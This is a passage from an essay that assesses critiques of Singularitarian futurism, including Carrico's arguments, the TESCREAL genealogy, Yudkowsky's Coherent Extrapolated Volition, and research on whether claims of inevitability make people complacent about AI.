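Carrico makes the same complaint about the Singularitarians' opponents. The people he calls bioconservatives would ban safe and wanted medical treatments as unnatural, imposing one group's picture of a human being on everyone. He otherwise uses C. S. Lewis as an ally, but he considers the supposedly universal moral code behind Lewis's warnings to be largely that of a comfortable English Christian in an age of empire.

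The claim about hidden aims does not fit every futurist. In 2000 Yudkowsky openly listed his values, with names such as Apotheosis. The claim fits Kurzweil better, since he denies that his forecast is utopian.

Carrico also claims more than he needs to when he says that ends can never progress and that people can only narrow or multiply them. Most people would say that a society that abolishes slavery has improved its ends. If they are wrong, it is hard to see why Carrico's own ideal, in which everyone has a say in the decisions that affect them, is an improvement on aristocracy. His reply would be that democrats, unlike dogmatists, leave their own norms open to argument, including the question of what counts as a say. But his case against the futurists requires only that people disagree about ends now, not a theory of whether ends can progress.

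### Natality and power

Carrico takes much of his idea of "futurity", his alternative to The Future, from Arendt. She thought Western political thinkers had dwelt too much on death and insecurity, and in *The Human Condition* (1958) she proposed that they attend to birth instead. Every newborn is someone who has never existed before and may begin something nobody foresaw. Arendt called this capacity "natality" and held that people exercise it again whenever they act in public. Nobody can know the results of an action in advance because they depend on how other people respond, so futurity stays open and no forecaster can describe it.

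Arendt's distinction between power and violence explains why Carrico thinks such a picture can do harm. Arendt thought the two were opposites, though people usually regard violence as an extreme form of power. Power, in her sense, arises when people act together and disappears when the group breaks up. Violence depends on instruments, so one man with a machine gun can make a crowd obey him without anyone's support. Carrico adds that people can lose their power without any gun if they all stop questioning a goal, because they are then carrying out a plan rather than deciding anything together. A forecaster who treats citizens as means to a predicted result encourages this, which is why Carrico describes the foreclosure of futurity as a kind of violence.

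Calling a TED talk violence stretches the word too far, since the audience can walk out and Arendt wanted to keep violence distinct from other ways of influencing people. It is more plausible to claim only that people who take a goal as given lose a chance to decide on it together.

Carrico also leaves out Arendt's own remedy for unpredictability, the promise. People who cannot foresee what others will do can still bind themselves through contracts, treaties and constitutions, and so make a small part of the future dependable. In 2019 the British Parliament committed the country to net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The law sets out a single future in order to rule out others, but elected representatives chose it and their successors can repeal it. Describing a future in detail is not undemocratic if the people who have to live in it can adopt, amend or reject the description.

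### Is a climate projection "The Future"?

Climate science is a hard case for Carrico because he depends on it. He complains that futurists keep making promises while the average global temperature is "ominously rising", and he clearly expects readers to worry about what comes next. If every projection only expressed some group's fears, ExxonMobil could dismiss projections of further warming on the same grounds.

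His argument mostly doesn't apply to the climate projections themselves. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published results for five scenarios. Its best estimates of warming by the end of the century, compared with the late nineteenth century, ranged from 1.4 °C if countries cut emissions steeply and immediately to 4.4 °C if emissions roughly doubled by 2050. Each figure depends on what people do. The IPCC did not say which scenario would happen, and readers can see what would have to change to avoid 4.4 °C of warming.

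Economists make a value judgment when they put a price on the warming. They compare future damage with present costs using a discount rate, which reduces the value of a loss the further away it is. A trillion dollars of damage a hundred years from now counts as about $250 billion today at 1.4 per cent a year, the rate in Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government. At 4 per cent, nearer to the market returns that Nordhaus preferred, it counts as about $20 billion. Much of this difference comes from a disagreement about how much people alive now should give up for people not yet born, which measurement cannot settle. An official who reports only the $20 billion figure, as though it were a physical fact, is doing what Carrico describes.

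The scenarios also reflect choices made by the people who wrote them. The storylines behind the IPCC's five scenarios all assume that the world economy keeps growing, and in 2021 the anthropologist Jason Hickel and colleagues objected that modellers were neglecting futures in which rich countries stop pursuing growth. Carrico anticipated this kind of complaint, saying that forecasters who offer four futures instead of one still confine people to "a handful of choices on a menu". But other people can add scenarios, as Hickel and his colleagues wanted to do, and without any scenarios voters would find it harder to learn what their choices are.

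### Trends, and a prediction of Carrico's own

Carrico's attack on trends is harder to defend. He writes that a trend is a story somebody constructs afterwards and then projects forward, which makes it a prescription "masquerading" as a description. Yet he grants that every real discipline "has a foresight dimension". Scientists model how things behave under different conditions, and people form sensible expectations from those models. He therefore accepts foresight based on models but not on trends.

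Carrico is right that a trend has no force of its own, which was also Popper's point. But people often have good reason to rely on a trend before anyone has a model. Doctors who see cases of an unknown disease doubling every week should prepare more beds, even before they know how it spreads. Carrico uses trends himself. Besides the rising temperature, he cites a generation of growing wealth concentration, and he objects to raising the retirement age, arguing that working people's life expectancy at retirement has not risen as much as US senators claim. These arguments would fail if trends were only stories. He can fairly criticize forecasters who leave out people's choices when a trend depends on them, and Kurzweil's curve is open to this criticism.

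*Anti-Futurological Critique in a Nutshell* (Carrico, 2015) dismissed futurology as marketing. In July 2015, Justin Waters raised a similar objection in the comments on Carrico's blog. He pointed out that Carrico had recently written that "the Big Database" is always framing us for eventual prosecution, and asked whether the criticism applied to Carrico's own predictions. Carrico replied that he was describing the present, not making a prediction. He said that companies and governments already sort people into profiles that could be used to sell them things or to prosecute them, and that the implications matter to people now.

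This is a fair defence of the sentence, because pointing out a present danger is not the same as predicting that harm will follow. But anyone could use the same defence. Kurzweil, for example, could say that he describes present rates of improvement whose implications matter to people now.

Carrico does make predictions elsewhere. In a text reproduced in P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism*, he is "absolutely certain" that if anything like radical life extension or machine intelligence ever arrived, it would come about through many piecemeal struggles among the people affected, and that none of today's arguments between futurists would have helped. This is a conditional forecast about politics, and he states it with more confidence than Vinge allowed himself about dates. Since Carrico also makes forecasts, he differs from the futurists he attacks in leaving the outcome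 to people who disagree, rather than deciding it for them in advance.

### The TESCREAL genealogy

Carrico explains what would be wrong with passing off one group's values as The Future, but does not establish that the people building AI form such a group. Gebru and Torres offer historical evidence that they do. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope that our descendants will spread through and remake the universe), Rationalism (the community Yudkowsky founded to improve human reasoning), effective altruism (which uses evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics). Gebru and Torres coined it while Torres was curating a series of articles on eugenics for Truthdig, according to that magazine's *What's Behind the Race to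 Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute DAIR, argues that the values motivating much of the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, and many trusted intelligence tests to identify the fit. Gebru and Torres see a second wave of eugenics in the late twentieth century, when genetic technologies let people imagine redesigning human beings instead of merely breeding them. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two periods. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards.

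Later connections are easier to document. Yudkowsky and Bostrom took part in the Extropians' email list. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Carrico observes that these organizations worked on much the same questions while distancing themselves from the word "transhumanism". In 2010 the founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped to start. So the claim that Singularitarians influenced the AI industry is well supported.

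The claim that all these people share one set of values is much weaker. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it will be responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be more obvious to a medieval peasant than their disagreements.

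Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. According to Globaia's digest of the 2024 paper, the thesis allows that not everyone associated with an ideology accepts all its tenets, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideas. Some have accepted the label, at least as a provocation. Torres (2023) notes in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen's Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while.

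Their politics have also varied widely. Alexander Thomas, a critic of transhumanism, counts among its forerunners in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* the socialist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, and among its modern wings both libertarians and social democrats. He finds a common attitude in a 1973 manifesto by the futurist FM-2030, which holds that no human predicament is permanent and no goal unattainable. Thomas calls this a position from nowhere, because its holders claim to have left all political disputes behind. But they still promise "enhancement", and calling a change an enhancement requires a view of what is better. The value these thinkers share is therefore probably narrower than Gebru and Torres suggest. They rank intelligence and the escape from limits above most other human goods, which neither socialism nor libertarianism implies.

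Longtermism is the clearest example of a value that looks like a fact. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread across the universe could simulate at least 10^58 human lives (a 1 followed by 58 zeros). *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (2026), by the literary scholars Boucher and McAvan, divides the ten billion people who will probably be alive mid-century by that number. On this measure, everyone then living would amount to one part in 10^48 of all possible value, and the paper calls the implications genocidal.

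The division is correct, but the conclusion also requires believing that value is the sum of lives, that possible lives count as much as actual ones, and that limits on what people may do to one another now do not constrain the calculation. Brennan replies that longtermists debate all of these assumptions and that most refuse to accept everything such sums imply. Still, writing the numbers with exponents can make an ethical theory look like astronomy, which is the kind of disguise Carrico has in mind.

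Other critics ask who counts as part of the "humanity" these plans claim to serve. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Europeans treated their idea of themselves as the definition of the human being. The paper applies her argument to the TESCREAL ideologies and contends that their promises to liberate all humanity do not include Black and marginalised people. This claim is about whom the people making the promises had in mind, and they could still sincerely believe that they meant everyone.

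### A shelf of novels

Boucher and McAvan offer a different kind of evidence, drawn from AI executives' reading of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. His novels are about the Culture, a galactic civilisation without money, poverty or compulsory work, in which superintelligent machines called Minds run almost everything. Elon Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist" of the kind Banks described, and named his family office after one of the novels, *Excession*. Jeff Bezos called the series a great favourite of his when Amazon planned to film it. Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club in 2015. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, considers the Culture the best picture of life after AGI.

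Some of Boucher and McAvan's details are less reliable. They say that Musk named two rockets after ships in *Excession*, but he named the floating platforms on which his rockets land, and he took the names from *The Player of Games*. Their abstract lists Altman among the declared admirers, but the article cites only commentators who associate his company with the books.

Boucher and McAvan also misreport the reasoning of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which shares its title with Becker's chapter, calls the Culture's values a winning strategy. They explain this by saying that the Culture uses AI to cut short competition and violence, but Amodei's own reason was that such values build up from many small decisions whose moral force draws people onto the same side. He presents his own values as ones that tend to win, which is close to what Carrico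 objects to. But the values he names, such as fairness, cooperation and autonomy, are not held only by AI executives.

Many powerful people in one industry have chosen the same fictional society, which is striking but weak evidence about their values. Many readers without such power also like Banks's novels, and nobody has compared the executives' taste with that of other engineers their age. Banks was a socialist who despised the very rich, so admirers who had simply adopted his values would behave quite differently. Boucher and McAvan know this and argue that the executives misread him. They read the novels as deliberately ambivalent. Banks wrote that humans in the Culture have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", and its secret service, Special Circumstances, manipulates other civilisations for their own good. A reader who misses the irony can conclude that it is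 acceptable for a clever few to do harm now for the sake of abundance later.

Banks gave the Culture politics, although Boucher and McAvan describe it as an order beyond politics. In his essay "A Few Notes on the Culture", he explained that any citizen may call a referendum on any issue and that everyone has one vote. The executives' public praise tends to focus on the Minds and the abundance. If they have left out the voting, that omission supports the critics better than the reading list does.

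What executives say about technology and society is probably better evidence than the books on their shelves. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of the language of leading AI executives, identifies a belief that goes beyond determinism. Those who hold it think the change technology brings is inherently progressive and superior to every other way of solving problems. This belief matches what Carrico describes as "progress" without a stated end.

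### Filling the gaps with the present

In *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights*, the novelist Cory Doctorow (2007) draws on the work of the psychologist Daniel Gilbert to explain why forecasts resemble the present. Gilbert found that people fill gaps in their memories with what they are experiencing now. Someone enjoying a good lunch will probably remember breakfast as delicious, while someone eating airline food will remember it as awful. Doctorow says people imagine the future the same way. They reason from evidence as far as they can, and where they are uncertain they "fill the void with the present day". Isaac Asimov, for example, wrote in the age of the New Deal and imagined planners who would rescue galactic civilisation through social intervention.

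If Doctorow is right, forecasts reflect their authors' own time most where there is the least evidence. That is awkward for anyone who accepts Vinge's opaque wall and then describes life beyond it. The novelist Damien Broderick, who had written a book about the Singularity, objected in the comments under the column. He thought it unfair to mock *Star Trek*'s writers for not knowing what people knew forty years later, and he insisted that the Singularity is a metaphor drawn from an exponential graph and has nothing to do with religion. But he conceded most of Doctorow's point by adding that everything beyond the graph is "guesswork and projection".

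Gilbert's finding applies to everyone, so it is not evidence that futurists are unusually parochial. Doctorow also suspects forecasters of having something to sell, but two of the predictions he lists, faster processors and more internet users, came true.

In 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 56 per cent of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. The gap may exist partly because experts have seen more of what the systems can do and partly because they are more likely to profit. Either way, a specialist who says we all look forward to the AI future is wrong to speak for everyone.

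### What a belief's origin can show

Most defenders of the Singularitarians reply to genealogies like Gebru and Torres's that a belief's origin does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, and researchers who use those methods to expose bias in algorithms have no reason to stop. Likewise, Huxley's beliefs have no bearing on whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some AI ethicists think these ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of research on aligning AI with human aims. The history alone does not establish that the research lacks intellectual legitimacy. Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who thinks AI might kill everybody within thirty years will worry about AI, while anyone who doesn't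 will worry more about the climate.

Brennan is right about the forecast but not about the values. Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether a universe full of digital minds would be a triumph. When someone claims that a goal is neutral, its origins and the people who never shared it are relevant. That history can't refute the forecast, but it can refute the claim to speak for everyone, which is all Carrico's argument requires.

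*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own talk of secular millenarianism to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century about determinism and Christian hopes for a perfected world. If coming from a narrow tradition discredited an idea, it would discredit this criticism too. Brennan also asks what Torres would put in place of the future they reject. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation and for humility towards nature, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies in incubators. The question is harsh but fair to ask of people who object that others have not considered the harm their ideals could do.

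The sociologist James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives a more political reply. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argued that democratic governments should make enhancement technologies safe and available to everybody. He and the researcher Eli Sennesh have criticised the attack on TESCREAL as a style of conspiracy theory that lumps together people with opposing politics. In Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), they discuss possible alternatives to "bourgeois futurism". They want the left to offer its own vision of the future instead of leaving the subject to billionaires.

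The charge of conspiracy theory is too strong, since the overlapping memberships Gebru and Torres describe are mostly a matter of public record. But Hughes is a counterexample to the idea that transhumanism belongs to one political camp. His practical disagreements with Carrico are also smaller than their tone suggests. Both men's principles favour public funding for patients who want treatments such as the first gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. US regulators approved that treatment in 2023, and its list price was $2.2 million. The two men differ over whether to organise a movement around a distant goal. Carrico thinks that people who identify with an imagined future lose touch with those who do not share it. Hughes can answer that socialists and suffragists also organised around societies that did not yet exist. The blogger who reproduced Carrico's text for the P2P Foundation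 agreed with his criticism but said he would still work with "democratically-minded transhumanists".

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky tried to design a goal for a superintelligence that would not impose its programmers' morality on everyone else. He rejected a fixed list of values because a machine that Athenians had programmed with one in the fifth century BC might still be protecting slavery today.

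Suppose a man asks you for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but you know the diamond is in box B. If you understand what he wants, you give him box B. Yudkowsky proposed that the machine do this for humanity as a whole. It would model each living person and work out what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, came closer to being who they wish to be, and "had grown up farther together" with other people. The machine would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agreed strongly enough and hold back where they conflicted. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for people to block an action than to cause one, so that a bare majority with mild preferences could not override a minority with strong objections.

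Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" partly to give people less reason to fight over who builds an advanced AI. If the programmers' own values have no special weight, a rival group has less to gain by building it first. He also hoped to leave humanity in charge of its own future. He soon described the document as out of date, and later writings on the idea treat it as a goal for very advanced systems that people already know how to control, not for the first ones.

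The proposal partly answers Carrico's charge. It is explicitly designed to avoid making one group's present values permanent, and it gives weight to people ignored in actual politics, such as children and people living under dictatorships. It is therefore inaccurate to say that Yudkowsky simply wants to impose Silicon Valley's tastes.

But the programmers still have to make choices that no calculation can settle. They decide whose minds to include. Yudkowsky included people now alive and left out animals and the dead. They decide what counts as knowing more or growing up together. The order in which people learn things may matter, since someone who studies economics before meeting the poor may end up with different convictions from someone who meets the poor first. They also decide how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky hoped that the extrapolated wishes could correct a bad procedure, but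 the machine needs a procedure to work out those wishes.

A person may also reject what their improved self would want. The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a fully informed version of a person might differ so much from the actual person that its preferences have no authority over that person's life. Vinge had a similar fear about minds that grow forever. The man in the diamond example agrees with the correction as soon as he opens the box, but someone who hears that a wiser version of herself would give up her religion may not agree.

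Carrico's deepest disagreement with Yudkowsky is about whether there is anything to extrapolate. Yudkowsky assumes that reflection improves people's ends and may bring them closer together. Carrico denies that ends progress, and he expects disagreement to last as long as there are different people. In the text that the P2P Foundation reproduced, he also insists that "technical calculations" are no substitute for politics, because people bring their political commitments to any technical assessment. Arendt's idea of power strengthens the objection, because she holds that power comes from people acting together, so a consensus that a machine infers gives them none.

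Suppose a perfect opinion poll could predict how every citizen would vote after a year of careful thought. Installing the predicted winner without an election might produce a better government than voting does. But no citizen would have decided anything or had the chance to persuade a neighbour, and anyone who suspected a mistake would have to appeal to the pollsters. Many people would reject this arrangement even if they trusted the poll completely.

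Yudkowsky can reply that people's extrapolated wishes might include the wish to decide for themselves, in which case the machine would leave them alone. This is possible, and the result would be more democratic than most plans for superintelligence. But people would then govern themselves because the machine had calculated that they wanted to. Yudkowsky did consider a final check in which one person, rather than an electorate, would look at the predicted outcome and could veto it but not change it.

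Yudkowsky's proposal is easier to defend as an instruction for a machine that people have already agreed to build. A public that had argued about superintelligence and decided in favour of it would still need to tell the machine what to do, and might prefer his proposal to a list of rules written by a committee. Without that decision, a small group of programmers would be switching the machine on for billions of people whose opinions had only been simulated.

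## Complacency and consumption

If Yudkowsky's machine worked, people would get what they wanted without having to do anything. Carrico thinks futurists already offer the public a similarly passive role, except that they also expect people to buy things.

He makes the psychological claim that people who believe an outcome is certain stop trying to change it. He also makes the economic claim that futurists help to sell products and shares, and invite people to take part in change by buying things. Either claim can be true without the other, because someone can buy a new phone without any opinion about where technology is heading, and a fatalist may buy nothing.

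### From stock tips to immortality

Carrico divides futurologists partly by what they sell. Mainstream futurologists work in advertising and consultancy and for investors. They encourage people to buy more than they otherwise would, and they make short-term predictions for investors to profit from, although he thinks only inside information can make such predictions reliable. Superlative futurists make long-term predictions that nobody can check yet. They promise superintelligence, superabundance and what he calls "supercapacitation", which covers enhanced bodies and often "superlongevity", or near-immortality. They appeal to the fear of death, and their followers give gurus "unearned attention and money" in return.

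Carrico thinks both groups use the same technique. He argues that a futurist's scenario is a science fiction story without the plot or convincing characters, leaving only the scenery for readers to imagine themselves in. A reader who pictures herself in the kitchen of 2050 begins to want what is in it, much as she might when looking at a furniture catalogue. The superlative futurist offers a robot body instead of a kitchen, but readers come to want it in the same way.

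Kurzweil's career supports the idea of a continuum. In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), he and the physician Terry Grossman advised readers to stay healthy until later technologies could extend their lives indefinitely. The two men also went into business selling vitamins and supplements, which tied this superlative promise to an ordinary consumer product.

The economic claim is easiest to demonstrate for shares. The finance scholars Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that gave themselves internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares gained about 74 per cent more than would otherwise be expected. The gain did not depend on how much business a company did on the internet, so investors were evidently paying for an association with the future.

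Advertisers do not always want a passive public, however. At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors carried visitors over an enormous model of the America of 1960, full of motorways, and gave them badges that read "I have seen the future". The company wanted to sell cars, but consumers could not buy the motorways themselves. The columnist Walter Lippmann remarked that General Motors had spent a small fortune persuading Americans to rebuild their cities and highways at public expense. Congress paid for a national motorway network in 1956. Carrico could reply that the company had still chosen which future to promote, but a company that promotes a future built on public works is inviting people to act politically as well as to consume.

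### Nine billion problem solvers

In *Schlock and Awesome; Or, The Futurists Are Worse Than You Think* (2012), Carrico attacks the futurist Patrick Tucker for his review of *Abundance*, a book by Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler. Diamandis runs the X Prize Foundation, which offers prizes for technical feats, and co-founded Singularity University, a training centre in Silicon Valley. Tucker began his review with warnings about energy, hunger and water, then repeated the book's reassurance that the nine billion people of 2050 will also be nine billion potential problem solvers. Carrico objects that everyone is born needing food, but nobody is born with an education, access to law or influence. He thinks Diamandis and Kotler are telling comfortable readers that the coming disasters will not reach them.

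Tucker replied in the comments that "solutions help promote action better than problems presented without new solutions". He saw optimism as a cure for complacency. Carrico answered that he placed his hopes in research and democratic struggle, and that cheerleading did not help.

Neither man offered evidence, but a later experiment on climate messages suggests both were too confident about what a change of tone can do. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Material that aroused negative emotions made people more willing to share information about climate change, but none of the eleven interventions got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

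In the same post, Carrico scoffed at the idea that anybody would ever buy Elon Musk's electric car. Tesla delivered about 1.8 million cars in 2023. This mistake matters to his argument because people who bought electric cars took part in a real change by doing so. In Norway, almost nine out of ten new cars sold in 2024 were fully electric. But Norwegian governments had for decades exempted electric cars from the heavy taxes on petrol cars, so each buyer was also responding to a political decision. Carrico is right that Musk depended on public money, including a $465 million federal loan to Tesla, but he is wrong to treat consumption and politics as opposed in every case.

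### Better potato chips

Carrico also complains that the futures on offer hardly differ from the present. In *techniques of futurity against future* (2016), he accuses "tech talkers" of "substituting consumption for participation" and "status-quo amplification for progress". The title of the first entry in his *Top Posts for 2012*, "The Unbearable Stasis of 'Accelerating Change'", expresses the same complaint as a paradox.

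io9's *Why the Singularity isn’t going to happen* provides a good example. Its writer once met a believer who claimed that eating potato chips after the Singularity would bring on ecstasy, because people with heightened senses could give their whole attention to "the ultimate chippiness of the chip". He imagined a stronger version of a pleasure he already had. He apparently gave no thought to who would make the chips, who would own the machines that made them, or whether anyone would still want chips.

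The essay contrasts this with the history of two earlier technologies. Penicillin cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, but bacteria then evolved resistance to it. Pamphleteers of the industrial age promised a life of leisure, but when Friedrich Engels walked through Manchester in the mid-nineteenth century, he was shocked by what pollution and factory life had done to people. The writer concludes that people who expect heaven do not plan for side effects. People can be complacent in this way without thinking the Singularity is inevitable.

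The essay exaggerates when it says that penicillin left people just as vulnerable to disease in the long run. An infected cut is still far less likely to kill someone in a rich country than it was in 1930, although antibiotic resistance is a serious danger. The potato chip enthusiast is also a poor representative of the movement's main writers. Vinge expected a world he could not describe, which is close to io9's view that the future is "a mutated bacteria that you never saw coming". By 2001 Yudkowsky was working mainly on how a superintelligence might go wrong.

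The example is more damaging to promises of superabundance. Carrico recalls that earlier forecasters said automation would inevitably bring mass prosperity and more leisure. Productivity did rise, but without strong collective bargaining or progressive taxation, the richest people took most of the gains. A forecaster who promises plenty without discussing unions or taxes assumes that today's ways of distributing wealth will either work well or not matter.

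### Does certainty make people stop trying?

Critics attribute to believers in an inevitable Singularity a kind of reasoning that ancient philosophers called the idle argument. According to this argument, if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic Chrysippus, who believed in fate, replied that you may be fated both to recover and to call the doctor. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marxists in a similar way. He argued that workers who thought socialism inevitable could sensibly fight for it, since it was inevitable only because of what workers would do, and an earlier victory would spare people some misery.

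So believing that something is inevitable is not by itself a good reason not to take part. But people may lose interest anyway, and psychologists have tested a similar idea.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, asked whether people come to like what they expect. In the week before the US presidential election of 2000, they surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. The survey began with a prediction from experts who had supposedly called the last four elections to within one per cent. In one version the experts predicted that Gore would win by 51 per cent to 43, in another that Bush would win by the same margin, and in three others a result in between. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

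Republicans rated Bush higher when he seemed more likely to win, and both Republicans and Democrats rated Gore higher when his chances looked better. Democrats also rated Bush slightly higher as his chances rose, but that result fell just short of statistical significance. Independents and undecided voters did not change their ratings. Psychologists call adjusting preferences to fit expected outcomes rationalisation.

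In a second study, 203 Stanford students read that there was a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a large or small change in their tuition fees. A large increase seemed less bad the more likely it was, and a large cut seemed less attractive the less likely it was. The likelihood of a small change did not affect how they felt about it. Students rationalised only when they had something at stake, which fits poorly with the view that forecasts make an inattentive public complacent. The groups were small, with about 17 students for each of the twelve versions of the question.

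*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) investigates why people sometimes want a thing more because someone is taking it away, a response known as reactance. In the study, 76 undergraduates read that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing further. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

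Compared with the first group, students viewed lower limits more favorably if the law they faced was certain and less favorably if it was probable. The p-values were .04 and .06, on either side of the usual .05 cut-off, so the overall result is fragile. It was stronger among frequent drivers, and students who rarely drove showed neither response.

The second experiment tested how 258 American adults reacted to a ban on using a phone while driving. Those who read that the ban was certain cared less about being able to use their phones at the wheel, while those who read that officials might still reject it cared more. The second group resisted about as much when the chance of rejection was described as small as when it was described as reasonable. Neither response appeared among people who read that the ban would apply in India, so participants were probably not just inferring from the government's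 resolve that the ban was a good idea.

These results give Carrico some support on a point that his critics might call a quibble over words. A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 95 per cent chance leaves a small possibility that it will not arrive, and that kind of possibility provoked resistance in the experiment. Saying that it is coming whatever governments decide removes that possibility and might therefore make people more accepting, even though the two forecasts are nearly the same.

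The 2002 and 2012 papers share an author, but their findings partly conflict. Kay's students found a large fee increase more tolerable when it was 80 per cent likely than when it was 20 per cent likely, whereas Laurin's drivers resisted a ban that was very likely. One possible reason is that a ban takes away a freedom, while an election or a change in fees may not feel like a loss of freedom. People could see superintelligence either way. A translator who expects to lose her trade may react as the drivers did, while someone who thinks of AI as a national event, like an election, may adapt to it in advance.

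Laurin later looked for rationalisation outside the laboratory. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies, covering San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. In each case people rationalised the change more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before, when they already expected it. Expectation alone had therefore not produced the full effect. If AI works the same way, releasing a product does more to reconcile people to it than predicting it does. A company that puts a chatbot on hundreds of millions of phones before any public debate would then gain a degree of acceptance that a futurist's predictions could not produce.

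All these studies measured what people liked, but the charge of complacency is about what they do. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes came closer to measuring that in an experiment published in 2020. People who saw an election forecast that gave a candidate's chance of winning became more certain of the result. In a game where casting a vote cost a little money, lopsided odds made players less willing to pay. These players may have concluded that one more vote would change nothing, which is often true, whether or not they were pleased with the likely winner.

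### What nobody has tested about AI

Nobody appears to have published the experiment needed to test the charge that Singularity futurism makes people politically complacent. A researcher would tell some people that advanced AI is inevitable and others that it depends on political decisions, then record who writes to a legislator, joins a campaign or gives money. Until someone does this, critics are extrapolating from research on speed limits and tuition fees.

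The closest evidence comes from a study that gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and made people keener on AI-enabled appliances, which is close to what Carrico would predict. But the same messages also raised support for government subsidies to help people adopt such technology, so people who heard them were still interested in politics and wanted a different policy.

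*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. Using surveys from five countries, the paper also identifies a group it calls "Tech-Positive Urbanites" as especially receptive to everyday concerns and more likely to take part in civic action. If that is right, people who are enthusiastic about technology can also be politically active. But respondents who say a message would move them to act may not follow through.

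### Busy believers and a worried public

The people who most firmly expect superintelligence often act on that expectation. Yudkowsky has spent his working life on the subject. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given several hundred million dollars for work on the risks of advanced AI. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition.

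Not all of these careers involve sacrifice, since AI companies pay very well. Carrico also already counts donations as part of what gurus extract from their followers, which would make a gift to a research institute another purchase. But if giving money, changing careers and forfeiting shares all count as consumption, it is hard to imagine what a believer could do to prove him wrong.

The wider public is not complacent in the ordinary sense either. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a 2026 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 67 per cent of Americans said they had used AI at least a few times in the past month, yet majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done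 too little about AI. Many users must therefore also want regulation, so using the products has not replaced the wish for a political response.

People can tell a pollster what they want without acting on it, though, and AI has been slow to divide voters. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not become a strongly polarising issue. They examined what people know about AI and automation and what economic effects they expect. Either factor could plausibly explain why voters have been quiet, even if none of them believe that AI is unstoppable.

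Resignation is another possibility, though critics tend to conflate it with complacency. Unlike complacent people, who are content to let things happen, resigned people object but see no use in saying so. In 2015 Joseph Turow and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania found that 58 per cent of Americans both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and had come to accept that they had little. Many people may feel the same way about AI. Claims of inevitability could encourage resignation without making anyone like the technology more.

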